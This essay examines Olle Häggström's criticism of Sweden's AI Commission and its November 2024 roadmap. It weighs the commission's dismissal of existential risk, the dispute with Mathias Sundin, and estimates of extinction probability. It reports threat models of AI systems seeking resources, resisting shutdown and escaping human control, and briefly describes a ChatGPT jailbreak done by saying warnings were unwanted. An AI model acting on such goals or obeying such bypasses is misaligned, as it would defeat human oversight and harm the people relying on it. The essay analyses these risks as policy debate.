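# Olle Häggström's criticism of the Swedish government's AI Commission

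## Häggström, the commission and the first criticism, 2023 to March 2024

On 7 December 2023 the Swedish government appointed the AI Commission (AI-kommissionen) to strengthen the country's competitiveness in artificial intelligence. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who has long written about the dangers of AI, criticised the commission twice. In March 2024 he objected to one of its members. After the commission played down "speculative risks" in its November 2024 roadmap, he wrote in the magazine Kvartal about its treatment of existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

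### Häggström and his argument

Häggström has blogged at *Häggström hävdar* (roughly "Häggström claims") since 2011. On the forum LessWrong, Häggström (2025) describes himself as the author of five books. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he recalls that his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* treated AI as one of many technologies that could transform society. By May 2025, he had come to rank the handling of AI above climate change as the largest and most urgent question facing humanity, as he said in a lecture in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* (Häggström, 2025).

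In the spring of 2023 Häggström signed two open letters about AI. The first, published in March by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Häggström told GU Journal, the University of Gothenburg's magazine, that he had signed without hesitation but that a pause was not enough. He wanted development to stop so that legislation could catch up. The second, a one-sentence letter published in May by the Center for AI Safety, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 academics, researchers and technology leaders signed it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was first on the list, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was third. That November, Häggström gave the two letters some of the credit for the shift in the debate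 that had led governments to discuss catastrophic harm from AI at the Bletchley Park summit. The timing is consistent with his claim, but as a signatory he was judging his own side's influence.

The fullest statement of his case from these months is *Händelseutvecklingen 2021–2023* (2023), Häggström's bonus chapter for the new edition of his book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"). It starts from the possibility that AI will surpass humans in the abilities that matter in a contest for power. Häggström thinks the danger arrives once AI is better at enough of these abilities, even if it still fails at some task any child can manage. He singles out two of them, manipulating people through language and building AI. The second matters because a system that can improve itself can acquire other skills as it needs them.

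Häggström based his view of the timing partly on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she put the median date for AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution at 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040. Häggström considered the date very uncertain and thought the breakthrough could reasonably come before 2030 or be delayed into the 2040s or beyond.

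A common reply in 2023 was that language models do not think at all, so there was nothing to worry about. In *Are large language models intelligent?*, Häggström (2023) went through seven versions of this claim and argued that each, applied consistently, would also deny intelligence to people. For example, if a model cannot be intelligent because it consists of matrix multiplications, then a brain cannot be intelligent because it consists of atoms. This works well against the claim that the models have zero intelligence, but it does not show how capable they will become. His broader argument depends on that, and there he relies on the trend in AI capabilities.

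Häggström then turned to AI alignment, the problem of giving powerful AI systems goals compatible with human values and welfare. Developers in 2023 relied mainly on a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Häggström judged that this did not work, or at least not fully. ChatGPT, for example, refused to write a poem about how to hot-wire a car, but wrote it as soon as the user said that warnings were not wanted. He thought society could live with such lapses, but he worried about trying to control far more powerful systems with methods that already failed at times.

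That is an extrapolation, because a jailbroken chatbot shows only that its developers cannot fully fix its behaviour, not that a stronger system would try to take control. Häggström bases the latter claim on a theory set out earlier in the book, that an AI with almost any final goal has reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Someone who rejects the theory can accept everything he writes about jailbreaks without sharing his conclusion.

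Häggström's last point is that competition between AI companies brings dangerous systems closer and puts the companies under pressure to set aside the work that might make those systems safe. He includes OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which all profess to care about alignment. He proposes slowing down by agreement. In a later essay, *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, he adds that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in all relevant abilities) does not yet exist, so people can still choose not to create it.

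### The commission

When the government set up the commission, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson presented it as a matter of Swedish competitiveness. Its task was to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI in the country. Carl-Henric Svanberg, a former chief executive of the telecoms company Ericsson, chaired it. The ten members came from industry, universities, a trade union and Google DeepMind. One of them, Mathias Sundin, came from the optimist magazine Warp News.

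At its first meeting, on Friday 26 January 2024, AI-Kommissionen added what it called a high-level expert group of seven:

- Katarina Areskoug, former head of the European Commission's office in Sweden
- Börje Ekholm, chief executive of Ericsson
- Mats Granryd, director general of the mobile operators' association GSMA and chairman of the energy company Vattenfall
- Martin Lundstedt, chief executive of AB Volvo
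- Magnus Tyreman, former head of McKinsey in Europe
- Katrin Westling Palm, director general of the Swedish Tax Agency
- Nils Öberg, director general of the Swedish Social Insurance Agency

Svanberg said the group would bring practical experience from public administration and business. Susanne Ackum, dean of the business school at Linnaeus University, led the secretariat.

In Häggström's usage, AI safety concerns what happens once AI can rival humans for control, while AI ethics concerns harms from present systems, such as bias, deepfakes and loss of privacy. By that definition, the expert group had no one with a record in AI safety research. Its members were executives and senior officials whose expertise was in running large organisations. None of the ten commissioners appears to have been known for work on alignment or loss of control either. The closest link was one member's employer,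 Google DeepMind, which does such research and whose head had signed the extinction statement. This was an unsurprising choice of people for a commission on competitiveness, but it meant that no one there had studied existential risk professionally if the subject came up.

### Where the Swedish debate stood

The choice also matched the public debate at the time. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion pieces on AI in leading Swedish newspapers. They searched a press archive for the period from January 2000 to 25 October 2023, six weeks before the government appointed the commission, and found 318 articles, 74 of them really about AI. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided these among themselves and read them without the authors' names. They marked each article as centred on short-term risk, long-term risk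 or no risk. Long-term risk covered hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence.

| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia jointly | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 |

Academics led the debate, and politicians were fairly quiet. No politician wrote an article centred on long-term risk. The number of articles rose steeply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly because of articles on short-term risk. Articles on long-term risk also increased, but more modestly.

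For every group except the academics, the row totals that Bruinsma and colleagues print differ by one or two from the sum of the cells (the total for politicians is 14 articles, for instance, but the cells add up to 12). They also write that most articles had no core argument about risk, although by their own count 42 of the 74 did. They report no measure of agreement between the three coders, since each coder read a separate share of the texts. The broad pattern still holds, because the gaps between academics and politicians are much larger than the discrepancies.

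The study's breakdown by discipline shows how isolated Häggström's position was. Computer scientists contributed to 15 articles, none of them on long-term risk, while a single mathematician wrote four on the subject. The study doesn't name the mathematician, but Häggström is the obvious candidate, since it describes him elsewhere as a leading voice in the debate. Moa Johansson of Chalmers, one of the study's authors, had co-written an op-ed in February 2023 whose title says that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. She declared this, and a different coder handled the op-ed.

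When ministers chose the AI Commission's members, existential risk was a minority theme in the Swedish press, raised by a few academics from outside computer science. This helps to explain who was chosen, though the number of op-eds about a risk is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

### The quarrel with Mathias Sundin

Häggström and Sundin had clashed well before the appointment. In April 2023 Sundin, a former member of parliament for the Liberals and chairman of the Warp Institute foundation, attacked the pause letter in the newspaper Aftonbladet. According to *Week 15* (2023), a press review by FUF, a Swedish association for development issues, he argued that democratic countries were leading in AI and that a pause would let China, Russia and other malicious actors catch up. Häggström replied that avoiding disaster required agreements to slow the pace, and that Sundin took it for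 granted that Chinese companies would be less willing than American ones to cooperate. In his closing piece, Sundin called the threat of an AI apocalypse pure fantasy.

On 16 April Häggström wrote about the exchange in a blog post titled "Ett bottennapp i AI-debatten" ("A low point in the AI debate"). His main complaint was that most of his op-ed had sketched the theoretical grounds for treating AI as an existential threat, and that Sundin had answered none of it. Sundin had called the risks speculation and said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was not intelligent, "not even a little". In a later Twitter discussion, Sundin put the risk that AI would destroy humanity at 0%, arguing that humanity would prevent it.

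This last remark puts the two men closer to agreement than either seemed to notice. An estimate of zero risk that depends on successful prevention is a forecast about human effort, and it concedes that there is something to prevent. Häggström answered that he too hoped for successful prevention, but that people would hardly make the effort if they heard that the risk did not exist. He had the better argument on that point. He was weaker on China, where he met Sundin's assumption that Chinese firms would not cooperate with little more than the hope that they might. His tone did not help either. He compared Sundin to climate deniers and creationists, and remarked in a footnote that Sundin's highest academic merit, according to Wikipedia, was having once been a student teacher.

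Häggström later wrote that he had written one op-ed and two blog posts about Sundin in 2023. The second post may be the one on the intelligence of language models, published a week after the first. It does not mention Sundin by name, but a footnote in the first post had promised it in reply to his claim about GPT-4.

By the following spring Sundin was a member of the AI Commission. On 22 March 2024 he returned to the pause letter in a Quillette article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024). Its subheading states that being able to imagine a terrible event does not mean it will happen. His targets included Max Tegmark, the Swedish-born MIT physicist who had initiated the letter. Four days later, in *What Max Tegmark really said about AI risk*, Häggström (2024) accused Sundin of lying about Tegmark.

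The charge concerns Tegmark's appearance on 1 August 2023 in *Sommar*, a Swedish public radio programme. Sundin quoted a passage from the start of the show in which Tegmark says that the AI that people are trying to build "will probably annihilate all of humanity pretty soon". Sundin commented that there were "no ifs or buts" and no "10 percent risk", only a promise of "certain doom". Häggström accepted the quotation and its translation but objected to the comment.

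His first piece of evidence is the word "probably" (*antagligen* in Swedish) in the quotation itself. The rest comes from what Tegmark said afterwards. Within half a minute he asked what people could do today to change direction towards a more hopeful future. A little later he compared humanity to a child cycling towards a precipice despite repeated warnings, and said that if we avoid it "our future can become so much better than our past". Near the end of the first hour he described a superintelligence under human control that would cure all diseases, lift everyone out of poverty and stabilise the climate, and said he campaigned partly to preserve these possibilities. He also told listeners that humans are the ones building AI and that they will decide, provided they keep control.

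Sundin's position has some support. The opening passage is grim, Tegmark gives no percentage in it, and "probably" suggests that he thought extinction more likely than not. The "10 percent" also had a basis. In 2023, as GU Journal reported, Tegmark claimed that half of all AI researchers put the risk of AI causing humanity's downfall at about that figure. A listener could fairly call the radio version much darker. The hopeful passages all describe what happens if humanity changes course, which is compatible with thinking that it probably won't.

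But "certain doom" is still wrong, because Tegmark presented the catastrophe as likely and avoidable, and Sundin's summary drops both qualifications. The charge of misrepresentation holds, and anyone can check half of it against the words Sundin quoted. The charge of lying is harder to support. Häggström claims that Sundin gambled on Quillette's readers not knowing Swedish, yet Sundin kept the word "probably" in his English translation, where they could all see it. A hostile writer who heard only the gloom would also have written much the same paragraph.

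Häggström also accused Sundin, in passing, of continuing to misrepresent the point of his "Lex Luthor thought experiment" even after a long email exchange about it in December 2023. The post does not describe the experiment or quote what Sundin wrote about it, so readers cannot tell from it who was right.

Häggström could also be careless with an opponent's views. In a comment under the post, he placed Sundin among accelerationists who want to speed up development whatever the consequences and with no thought for safety. But Sundin had written in Aftonbladet, as quoted by FUF, that AI should be "used in the right way and by the right actors", which is thin as a safety policy but does show some thought for safety.

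At the end of the post, Häggström wrote that Sundin was mostly an example of the low level of debate among those who deny AI risk, but he worried that the appointment to the commission was "a small sign of governmental dysfunction". One unfair paragraph about a radio programme, published after the appointment, is weak evidence of that. The exchange of April 2023 is better evidence, because it took place in a national newspaper eight months before the government chose Sundin, and in it Sundin dismissed a field of research without engaging with it. Even so, he was one of ten members. A stronger complaint would have been that the commission had no one from that field, but Häggström did not make it in March 2024.

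## What the roadmap of November 2024 said about risk

The AI Commission delivered its roadmap eight months after Häggström's post about Sundin. The deadline was 1 July 2025, but Svanberg handed the document to Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, on 26 November 2024. The members wanted funding in the spring budget. In its slides for the press conference, the commission explained the early date with the phrase *fara vid dröjsmål*, "danger in delay".

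According to a translator's note in the Swedish AI Commission's *The AI Commission's Roadmap for Sweden* (2024), AI and machine translation produced most of the English version, with "fairly minimal human post-editing", so the Swedish text is more reliable where exact wording matters. AI-kommissionen (2025) reprinted the Swedish text in February 2025 as SOU 2025:12, together with the impact assessment that Swedish rules require of a government inquiry.

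### The diagnosis and the proposals

The commission concluded that Sweden was falling behind. Its main evidence was the Global AI Index, a ranking of 83 countries by Tortoise Media, in which Sweden fell from 17th place in 2023 to 25th in 2024. The commission acknowledged in an annex that part of the fall came from a change in the index, which began to make less allowance for differences in country size. But it argued that Finland and Denmark, which are smaller and should have suffered more from the change, fell only five and six places. Sweden's worst result was 57th place for government strategy, so the commission put much of the blame on weak political leadership.

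The roadmap made 75 proposals. It called on the government to adopt an AI strategy in 2025 and set up a task force in the Prime Minister's Office to carry it out. It also called on the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency to build a shared "AI workshop" where public bodies could develop AI services. Other proposals included centres of excellence, graduate schools for 600 doctoral students and AI education for the whole population. The proposals would cost SEK 16.7 billion over ten years, including SEK 11.5 billion in the first five. The goal was for Sweden to reach the index's top ten by 2030.

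| Area | SEK million over ten years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting-edge research | 6,550 | 39% |
| Public sector | 2,265 | 14% |
| Skills | 2,197 | 13% |
| International positions | 2,180 | 13% |
| Computing power | 1,755 | 11% |
| Security | 850 | 5% |
| Innovation, governance, data and inquiries | 915 | 5% |

The security money consists of SEK 500 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and SEK 350 million for a new AI safety institute. The institute's share is about 2% of the total, and less than the SEK 500 million the commission wanted to give public libraries to teach people about AI. Some of the research money could also have gone to safety, since universities competing for the centres of excellence could have proposed it as a subject, but none of the commission's 75 proposals mentions AI alignment.

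### The risks in the chapter on security

The commission discusses risk mainly in a chapter called "AI and societal security", which takes up seven of the roadmap's 133 pages. The government had asked the commission to analyse how AI could affect Sweden's security and democracy, and the chapter follows that request closely. It opens with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and with Sweden's dependence on computing power, chips and cloud services that other countries control.

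Most of the dangers the roadmap describes next come from people who use AI to do harm. Hostile states can produce disinformation in bulk, particularly before elections, and mount cyberattacks. Criminals can deceive public authorities and hide financial crime. A lone terrorist can get substantial help with planning an attack. The commission also covers accidents and breakdowns. It notes that seven in ten of the IT incidents reported to the Civil Contingencies Agency in 2023 had causes other than attacks, such as mistakes and system failures. An agency that has handed essential work to AI may be unable to go back to doing it by hand, so the commission wants plans for long outages and wants national security exercises to include AI scenarios.

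Two of the dangers are closer to Häggström's subject. The commission calls the risks of weapons that can kill without a human decision "obvious", and considers the continuing lack of clear international law a problem. It also warns that automated security systems could react too fast to a perceived threat and escalate a conflict before anyone understands what is happening. In both cases people temporarily lose control of a particular system, which could cause catastrophic harm without being existential. The commission does not give a numerical probability for any of these dangers.

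The roadmap describes using too little AI as a risk. Svanberg writes in his foreword that AI becomes a threat if Swedes "stand on the sidelines", and the introduction calls a passive approach the worst and riskiest option. According to AI-kommissionen's impact assessment, if the government did nothing, competitiveness would suffer, public services would miss out on savings, and a population that knew little about AI would be more exposed to malicious use.

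The commission's position on regulation reflects the same priority. It wanted Sweden to argue in the EU that rules should not unduly hamper European companies, and it advised against regulating too early in one of the slides from the press conference. Häggström had wanted legislation to come first.

### The passage on existential risk

Existential risk comes at the end of the chapter, under the heading "AI – an existential risk?". The passage is ten sentences long, about 250 words in a document of nearly 70,000. The introduction also mentions the subject briefly, as one of the concerns some people have about AI. The slide on security from the launch covers cyber research and the new institute but not existential risk. The press release, the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *AI Commission has presented proposals to the Government*, does not cover it either.

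The commission grants that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible and reports that some people expect it within a few years. It defines AGI loosely, without reference to human ability, as software that can handle a wide variety of tasks and is significantly more capable than the systems of 2024. The commission says that reaching AGI would open up enormous possibilities and need not be dangerous in itself. Häggström could accept all of this, because his argument concerns powerful systems that nobody has managed to align.

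The commission then describes the threat, which it attributes to "some". In their scenario, AI systems develop a will of their own and come to see humans as a threat to their survival or their goals. The English version introduces this with "This is because", as though the commission itself were explaining a fact. The Swedish *genom att* ("through") presents it as part of the view that the commission is reporting. The danger, the commission adds, is that the systems become more capable than humans, who then cannot prevent an "uncontrolled development".

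The commission did describe loss of control and something close to superintelligence, though the passage doesn't use that word. Its summary of the worry is recognisable but incomplete. "A will of their own" suggests a machine that rebels, whereas Häggström worries about one that pursues goals its developers got wrong. The passage also leaves out the difficulty of alignment and the competition between AI companies, which much of his argument depends on.

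The commission then mentions that people who warn of existential risk have proposed, among other things, a pause in AI development, and it cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023. It raises the objection that only malicious actors would gain from a pause, since they would probably ignore it. It names no source for this objection, which is close to what Sundin had argued in Aftonbladet in April 2023. The objection concerns whether a pause would work and has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

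The commission gives its own opinion only after this, in a single sentence. The first half says that the worry (*oron*) about "so-called existential risk" *måste beaktas*, "must be taken into account". This is stronger than saying that it should be considered, but a government can respond to public worry without thinking that the danger is real. In the second half, the commission regrets that parts of the public discussion have tended to focus on *spekulativa risker med mycket låg sannolikhet*, "speculative risks with very low probability". It doesn't say outright that existential risk is one of these, but under that heading the sentence is hard to read any other way.

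The final sentence refers back to the proposed institute and asks that society's work on AI risks be evidence-based.

The commission cites no evidence that the probability is "very low", and it gives no estimate, expert survey or argument to support that judgment. The passage's only footnote is to the pause letter, which argues that the risk is serious. The rest of the chapter's footnotes deal with matters such as Swedish security policy, cyber threats and autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the commission notes that the Bletchley summit of 2023 ordered a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, but it does not use this here.

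The roadmap's passage on risk also leaves out some of the people who are worried. The introduction cites the 2024 Nobel Prizes of Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, among others, as a sign of how far AI has come. Both men had signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Their signatures don't establish how likely extinction is, but the passage mentions only an unnamed "some" and a letter asking for a pause.

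The call for evidence is also hard to reconcile with what the commission wrote about adopting AI. There, Svanberg argued that Sweden could not wait for "total and complete knowledge", and the introduction praises earlier Swedish investments made "often on an uncertain evidence base". To promote the use of AI, the commission also endorsed a principle from crisis management that authorities should act when information is lacking. One defence of the difference, which the commission did not make, is that an agency can usually abandon an AI project that fails, while a pause in AI development would burden everyone.

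The commission's complaint about the public discussion is also doubtful, at least for Sweden. In the newspaper articles that Bruinsma and colleagues counted up to October 2023, long-term risk appeared much less often than short-term risk. The commission wrote only of "parts" of the discussion and may have meant the international debate or the following year, but it gave no examples.

### The proposed institute

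To meet the need for evidence, the commission proposed an *institut för AI-säkerhet*. The Swedish word *säkerhet* means both safety and security. An institute for AI safety would study whether AI systems behave as intended and stay under human control, while one for AI security might deal mostly with hackers, hostile states and critical infrastructure. The English roadmap mostly calls it an institute for AI security, but its list of costs has "AI safety institutes". The translation had little human editing, so neither term is good evidence of what the members meant.

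The commission evidently had safety in mind as well as security. A footnote in the Swedish text uses the English term "AI Safety Institute" for the kind of work that the EU's new AI Office would take on, and the commission names the existing institutes in Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as models.

The institute would be an independent public authority close to the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and to Cybercampus Sweden, a national centre for cybersecurity research that KTH hosts. It would mainly carry out and promote research on the risks of AI. It would also publish a yearly report on the most important questions, draw up guidelines, and work with institutes abroad and with the large AI companies, and it could host a testing laboratory. The commission proposed SEK 30 million a year to run it, slightly less than the SEK 35 million for the task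 force in the Prime Minister's Office. It also proposed a research fund of SEK 50 million. The fund appears in the cost table only in the first year, so the ten-year total is SEK 350 million.

The commission does not explicitly include or exclude catastrophic risk in these tasks. An AI-assisted attack on essential services would clearly belong, since the rest of the chapter is about such things. Loss of control over advanced AI would fit the wording of the main task, and the foreign models, the laboratory and the contacts with AI companies would be useful for studying it.

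Other details gave the institute less reason to study loss of control. The commission wanted an expert council with members from the armed forces, the signals intelligence agency, the Security Service, other authorities, universities and business. It also wanted the institute to concentrate on "actual" risks and to have a clear remit to point out when a risk proves "imaginary or exaggerated". It gave no matching instruction about underestimated risks, though the duty to draw attention to actual risks could cover them. The commission also called existential risks speculative and very unlikely. The text could have supported a director's decision either to study loss of control or to leave it alone.

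### Sundin's account

Sundin says he made the section on risk a priority in the commission's work and was satisfied with how it turned out. He called existential risk "bad science fiction" before Häggström criticized the roadmap. The phrase is consistent with his Quillette article of March 2024 and his estimate of 0% the year before.

The commission did not go that far. It accepted that AGI may come, perhaps soon, described how people could lose control of it and wrote that the concern must be taken into account. "Very low probability" is also not the same as zero, since even a very small chance of extinction might justify some precautions. Sundin, who rejects the risk altogether, was satisfied with the wording, and his account suggests that he had some influence on it. His account doesn't show how Svanberg and the other nine members understood the passage, which they all put their names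 to.

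## Häggström's criticism of the roadmap, and how well it holds

Two weeks after the AI Commission delivered its roadmap, Häggström mentioned the commission's chairman in an article about Geoffrey Hinton, titled "The Nobel laureate who changed his mind about AI" (translated from Swedish). Kvartal published it on 10 December 2024, the day Hinton and Demis Hassabis received their Nobel Prizes in Stockholm.

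### The Kvartal article

*Nobeldagen! Nu med AI-tema!* (Häggström, 2024), a blog post announcing the article, reprints its opening paragraphs. They begin with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which both laureates had signed, and then turn to Hinton. In spring 2023 he reversed his view of AI and left a lucrative research post at Google to speak more freely. On 8 October 2024 he told the press conference announcing the physics prize, by telephone, that he worried his and other researchers' work could end in AI systems "more intelligent than us, and which eventually take control". Häggström describes Hassabis as usually more restrained on the subject.

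The blog post promises an account of the intrigues that led to the present danger, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among the characters, "plus a little about the splashing in the Swedish duck pond". *Ankdammen*, the duck pond, is a Swedish idiom for a small, self-absorbed circle. Svanberg and Erik Slottner, the minister who received the roadmap, are the only Swedes on the list of characters. The post doesn't describe what either had said or done, but the metaphor is itself a criticism, suggesting that official Sweden is busy with its own small affairs while companies abroad build something that could end humanity.

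The roadmap gives this some support. Its introduction praises the two men's prizes as a sign of progress, so someone was still working on the text after 8 October. The commission nevertheless left out the warning about losing control of AI that Hinton gave that day.

A physics prize for work on neural networks does not recognize skill at forecasting, and a person could sign the 2023 statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. The signatures are stronger evidence against the commission's complaint about the public discussion, because the signatories were asking the world to take extinction risk seriously.

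Both laureates also called for strong regulation of AI at a news conference in Stockholm on the Saturday before the ceremony, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Hassabis added that the hard part was getting the rules right for such a fast-moving technology, a point the commission could have agreed with.

### Neglect, dismissal and competitiveness

In the following year Häggström mostly wrote about larger targets than a Swedish committee. In August 2025 he accused the leading AI companies of something close to "a unilateral moral trespass against humanity" in *With great power comes great responsibility* (Häggström, 2025). He had criticised politicians in a lecture in Lund that May, and in *AI-utvecklingen måste stävjas snarast möjligt* (Häggström, 2026), an essay for the magazine Opulens, he tried to explain why policymakers pay so little attention to the risk. Neither the lecture nor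 the essay names the AI Commission, but both contain charges that could apply to it, some of which fit the roadmap better than others.

In the Opulens essay, Häggström complains that the media, the public and policymakers have given AI catastrophe very little attention. The Swedish AI Commission did not ignore it, but drew few conclusions from its description of the danger. For example, it reported that AGI might arrive within a few years, but proposed centres of excellence that would run for ten years. In its security chapter, it calls for contingency plans in case AI systems break down, but not in case they become far more capable than expected.

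Häggström takes the short forecasts much more seriously than the commission does. In a blog post of 6 January 2025, he called it "reckless and irrational" to take for granted that insiders who expect transformative AI in the 2020s are wrong. Three months later, in *Recommending the AI 2027 report by Kokotajlo and collaborators* (Häggström, 2025), he recommended a scenario by a group of forecasters as the best guide to the next few years. In that scenario, AI matches the best human AI developers in 2027, and in one of the two endings humanity is extinct by 2030. The commission's goal for 2030 was a place in the top ten of the Global AI Index. It never wrote that the short forecasts were wrong, but most of its planning assumes they are.

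*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) makes much the same case for concern as Häggström's bonus chapter of 2023. Häggström believes that the usual reason for inaction is denial. Some people deny that superhuman AI is possible, and others deny that it would ever want to harm humans. The commission did neither. It came close to granting that machines could surpass humans, and it left the timing open. To justify a "very low probability", it needed either a strong reason to doubt that the machines' goals would conflict with human welfare or confidence that people would prevent the disaster in time, which was Sundin's reason for putting the risk at zero. It gave neither, so the charge that it dismissed the risk without evidence holds.

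The commission could reply that the people who warn of catastrophe should supply the evidence, but Häggström had already argued, in a different case, that the burden of proof should lie on whoever claims that a risk is zero or negligible. In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment on whether GPT-4 helps people with tasks relevant to biological threats. Fifty biology undergraduates and fifty specialists with doctorates took part, some with GPT-4 and the internet and the others with only the internet. GPT-4 seemed to help, but OpenAI focused on whether the effect was statistically significant. On 29 February 2024, Häggström objected that a significance test limits the chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist, whereas in risk analysis the more serious mistake is to miss one that does.

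This can't be a general rule. Nobody can prove that every imaginable catastrophe is negligible, and a government that tried would have no time for other work. In the OpenAI case, Häggström had a separate reason to expect an effect, because GPT-4 had proved useful for so many other intellectual tasks. For an AI takeover, he has the theory about intermediate goals and cites laboratory findings of AI systems misbehaving despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. Those reasons are strong enough that a government committee owes its readers an argument.

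The charge about competitiveness comes from the Lund lecture, where Häggström called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a low point at which safety was neglected while leading politicians outbid each other on AI spending. The roadmap has the same priorities in a milder form, with about 2% of its money going to the institute. The government had asked for proposals on competitiveness, so it's hard to blame the commission for providing them. But this defence is weakened by the commission's own summary, which says the task was to strengthen AI "in a sustainable and safe way".

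The commission's regret about "speculative risks" is also part of an older dispute between people who study AI's present harms and people who study loss of control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) discusses the hostility between the two groups, who often accuse each other of wasting time and resources. He considers this very unproductive. In September 2024 he praised a US Senate hearing where witnesses from both groups stressed what they agreed on, including the need for regulation, whereas the commission set the two concerns against each other.

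### How low is "very low"?

The commission gave no figure, but it could have consulted surveys. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% for another version of the question, which named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Max Tegmark's 10% claim, which GU Journal reported, simplifies these results.

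Few people would call 5% very low if the outcome is the end of humanity. But the survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been keener to answer. The median was also higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. This suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

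The commission would have done better to use a forecasting tournament held in 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) compares the forecasts of subject experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. Even the lower figure, about one in 260, would be unacceptable for a nuclear reactor. Both figures are old, since they predate the release of ChatGPT.

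Some individuals give much higher estimates. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25% in 2023. Häggström's own estimate is well into double digits.

The best defence of the commission here is that all these numbers are judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. Häggström concedes that no reliable estimates exist for the release of new AI models, and he gives no derivation for his own double-digit figure. A committee making practical proposals could reasonably focus on risks with documented incidents. However, if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can know that it is very low, and on this reasoning the commission should have called it unknown.

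There is less evidence for 2026. In January, Häggström wrote that a growing number of leading AI researchers, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were warning of the danger. This shows that some eminent researchers are worried, but it doesn't show how opinion divides across the field. In Lund, he had acknowledged that several people in his audience thought today's AI had nothing that deserved to be called intelligence.

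However, the risks under discussion have become more concrete. *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Digital Watch's summary of a session with digital ministers, reports that Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with each other, all of which reduces human oversight. In his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, Häggström discussed in April 2026 Anthropic's decision to withhold a new Claude model that it considered too dangerous for public release. A model can be dangerous without threatening humanity's existence, but "speculative" describes these risks less accurately than it did in 2024.

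### The taxi and the bridge

Even if the commission was right that the probability is low, that would not be enough to dismiss the risk. Häggström's manuscript of August 2025 opens with an example that shows why. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the gain is trivial next to the loss.

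Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman then still faced about whether to release GPT-5. He says the probability is known in the taxi but not for a new AI model, and the possible gains and losses are both much larger with AI. The driver also at least asks his passengers, while Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people he may be putting at risk. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint.

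He is right about consent, but the rest of his argument is less clear. An unknown probability could be far below 1%. AI could also save lives, which makes the choice much harder than one between lives and five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept an extinction risk of up to 2%, which he calls his "Faust parameter", because AI might rescue humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state a limit, but he warns against applying one to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them.

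The commission was not in Altman's position, since it had no model to release. Sweden is exposed to risks that developers like Altman choose to take, and it can object to them even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely.

Häggström's other precedent is closer to the commission's task. Physicists in the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, but three of them studied the question anyway, because even a small chance of killing everyone was a reason to investigate. Häggström writes as though their inconclusive report came before the first test in July 1945, but his reference list dates it to 1946.

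Another way to assess the risk is to multiply its probability by the number of deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Including future generations raises the figure to ten billion, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of ten quadrillion people. Häggström gives the first result serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. With Bostrom's largest population estimates, even an absurdly small risk would be enough to rule out crossing the street. Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour, and asks why anyone should argue about people a million years away when AI threatens to kill everyone by 2030. That argument can persuade only readers who already think the risk is substantial, and the commission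 didn't think so.

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on what "very low" means. If the state will pay SEK 35 million to prevent one death, the proposed institute, which would cost SEK 350 million over ten years, would have to save ten lives on average to justify its cost. If only the roughly ten million people in Sweden are counted, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. That is a thousandth of the risk if the probability is 0.1%, but all of it if the probability is one in a million.

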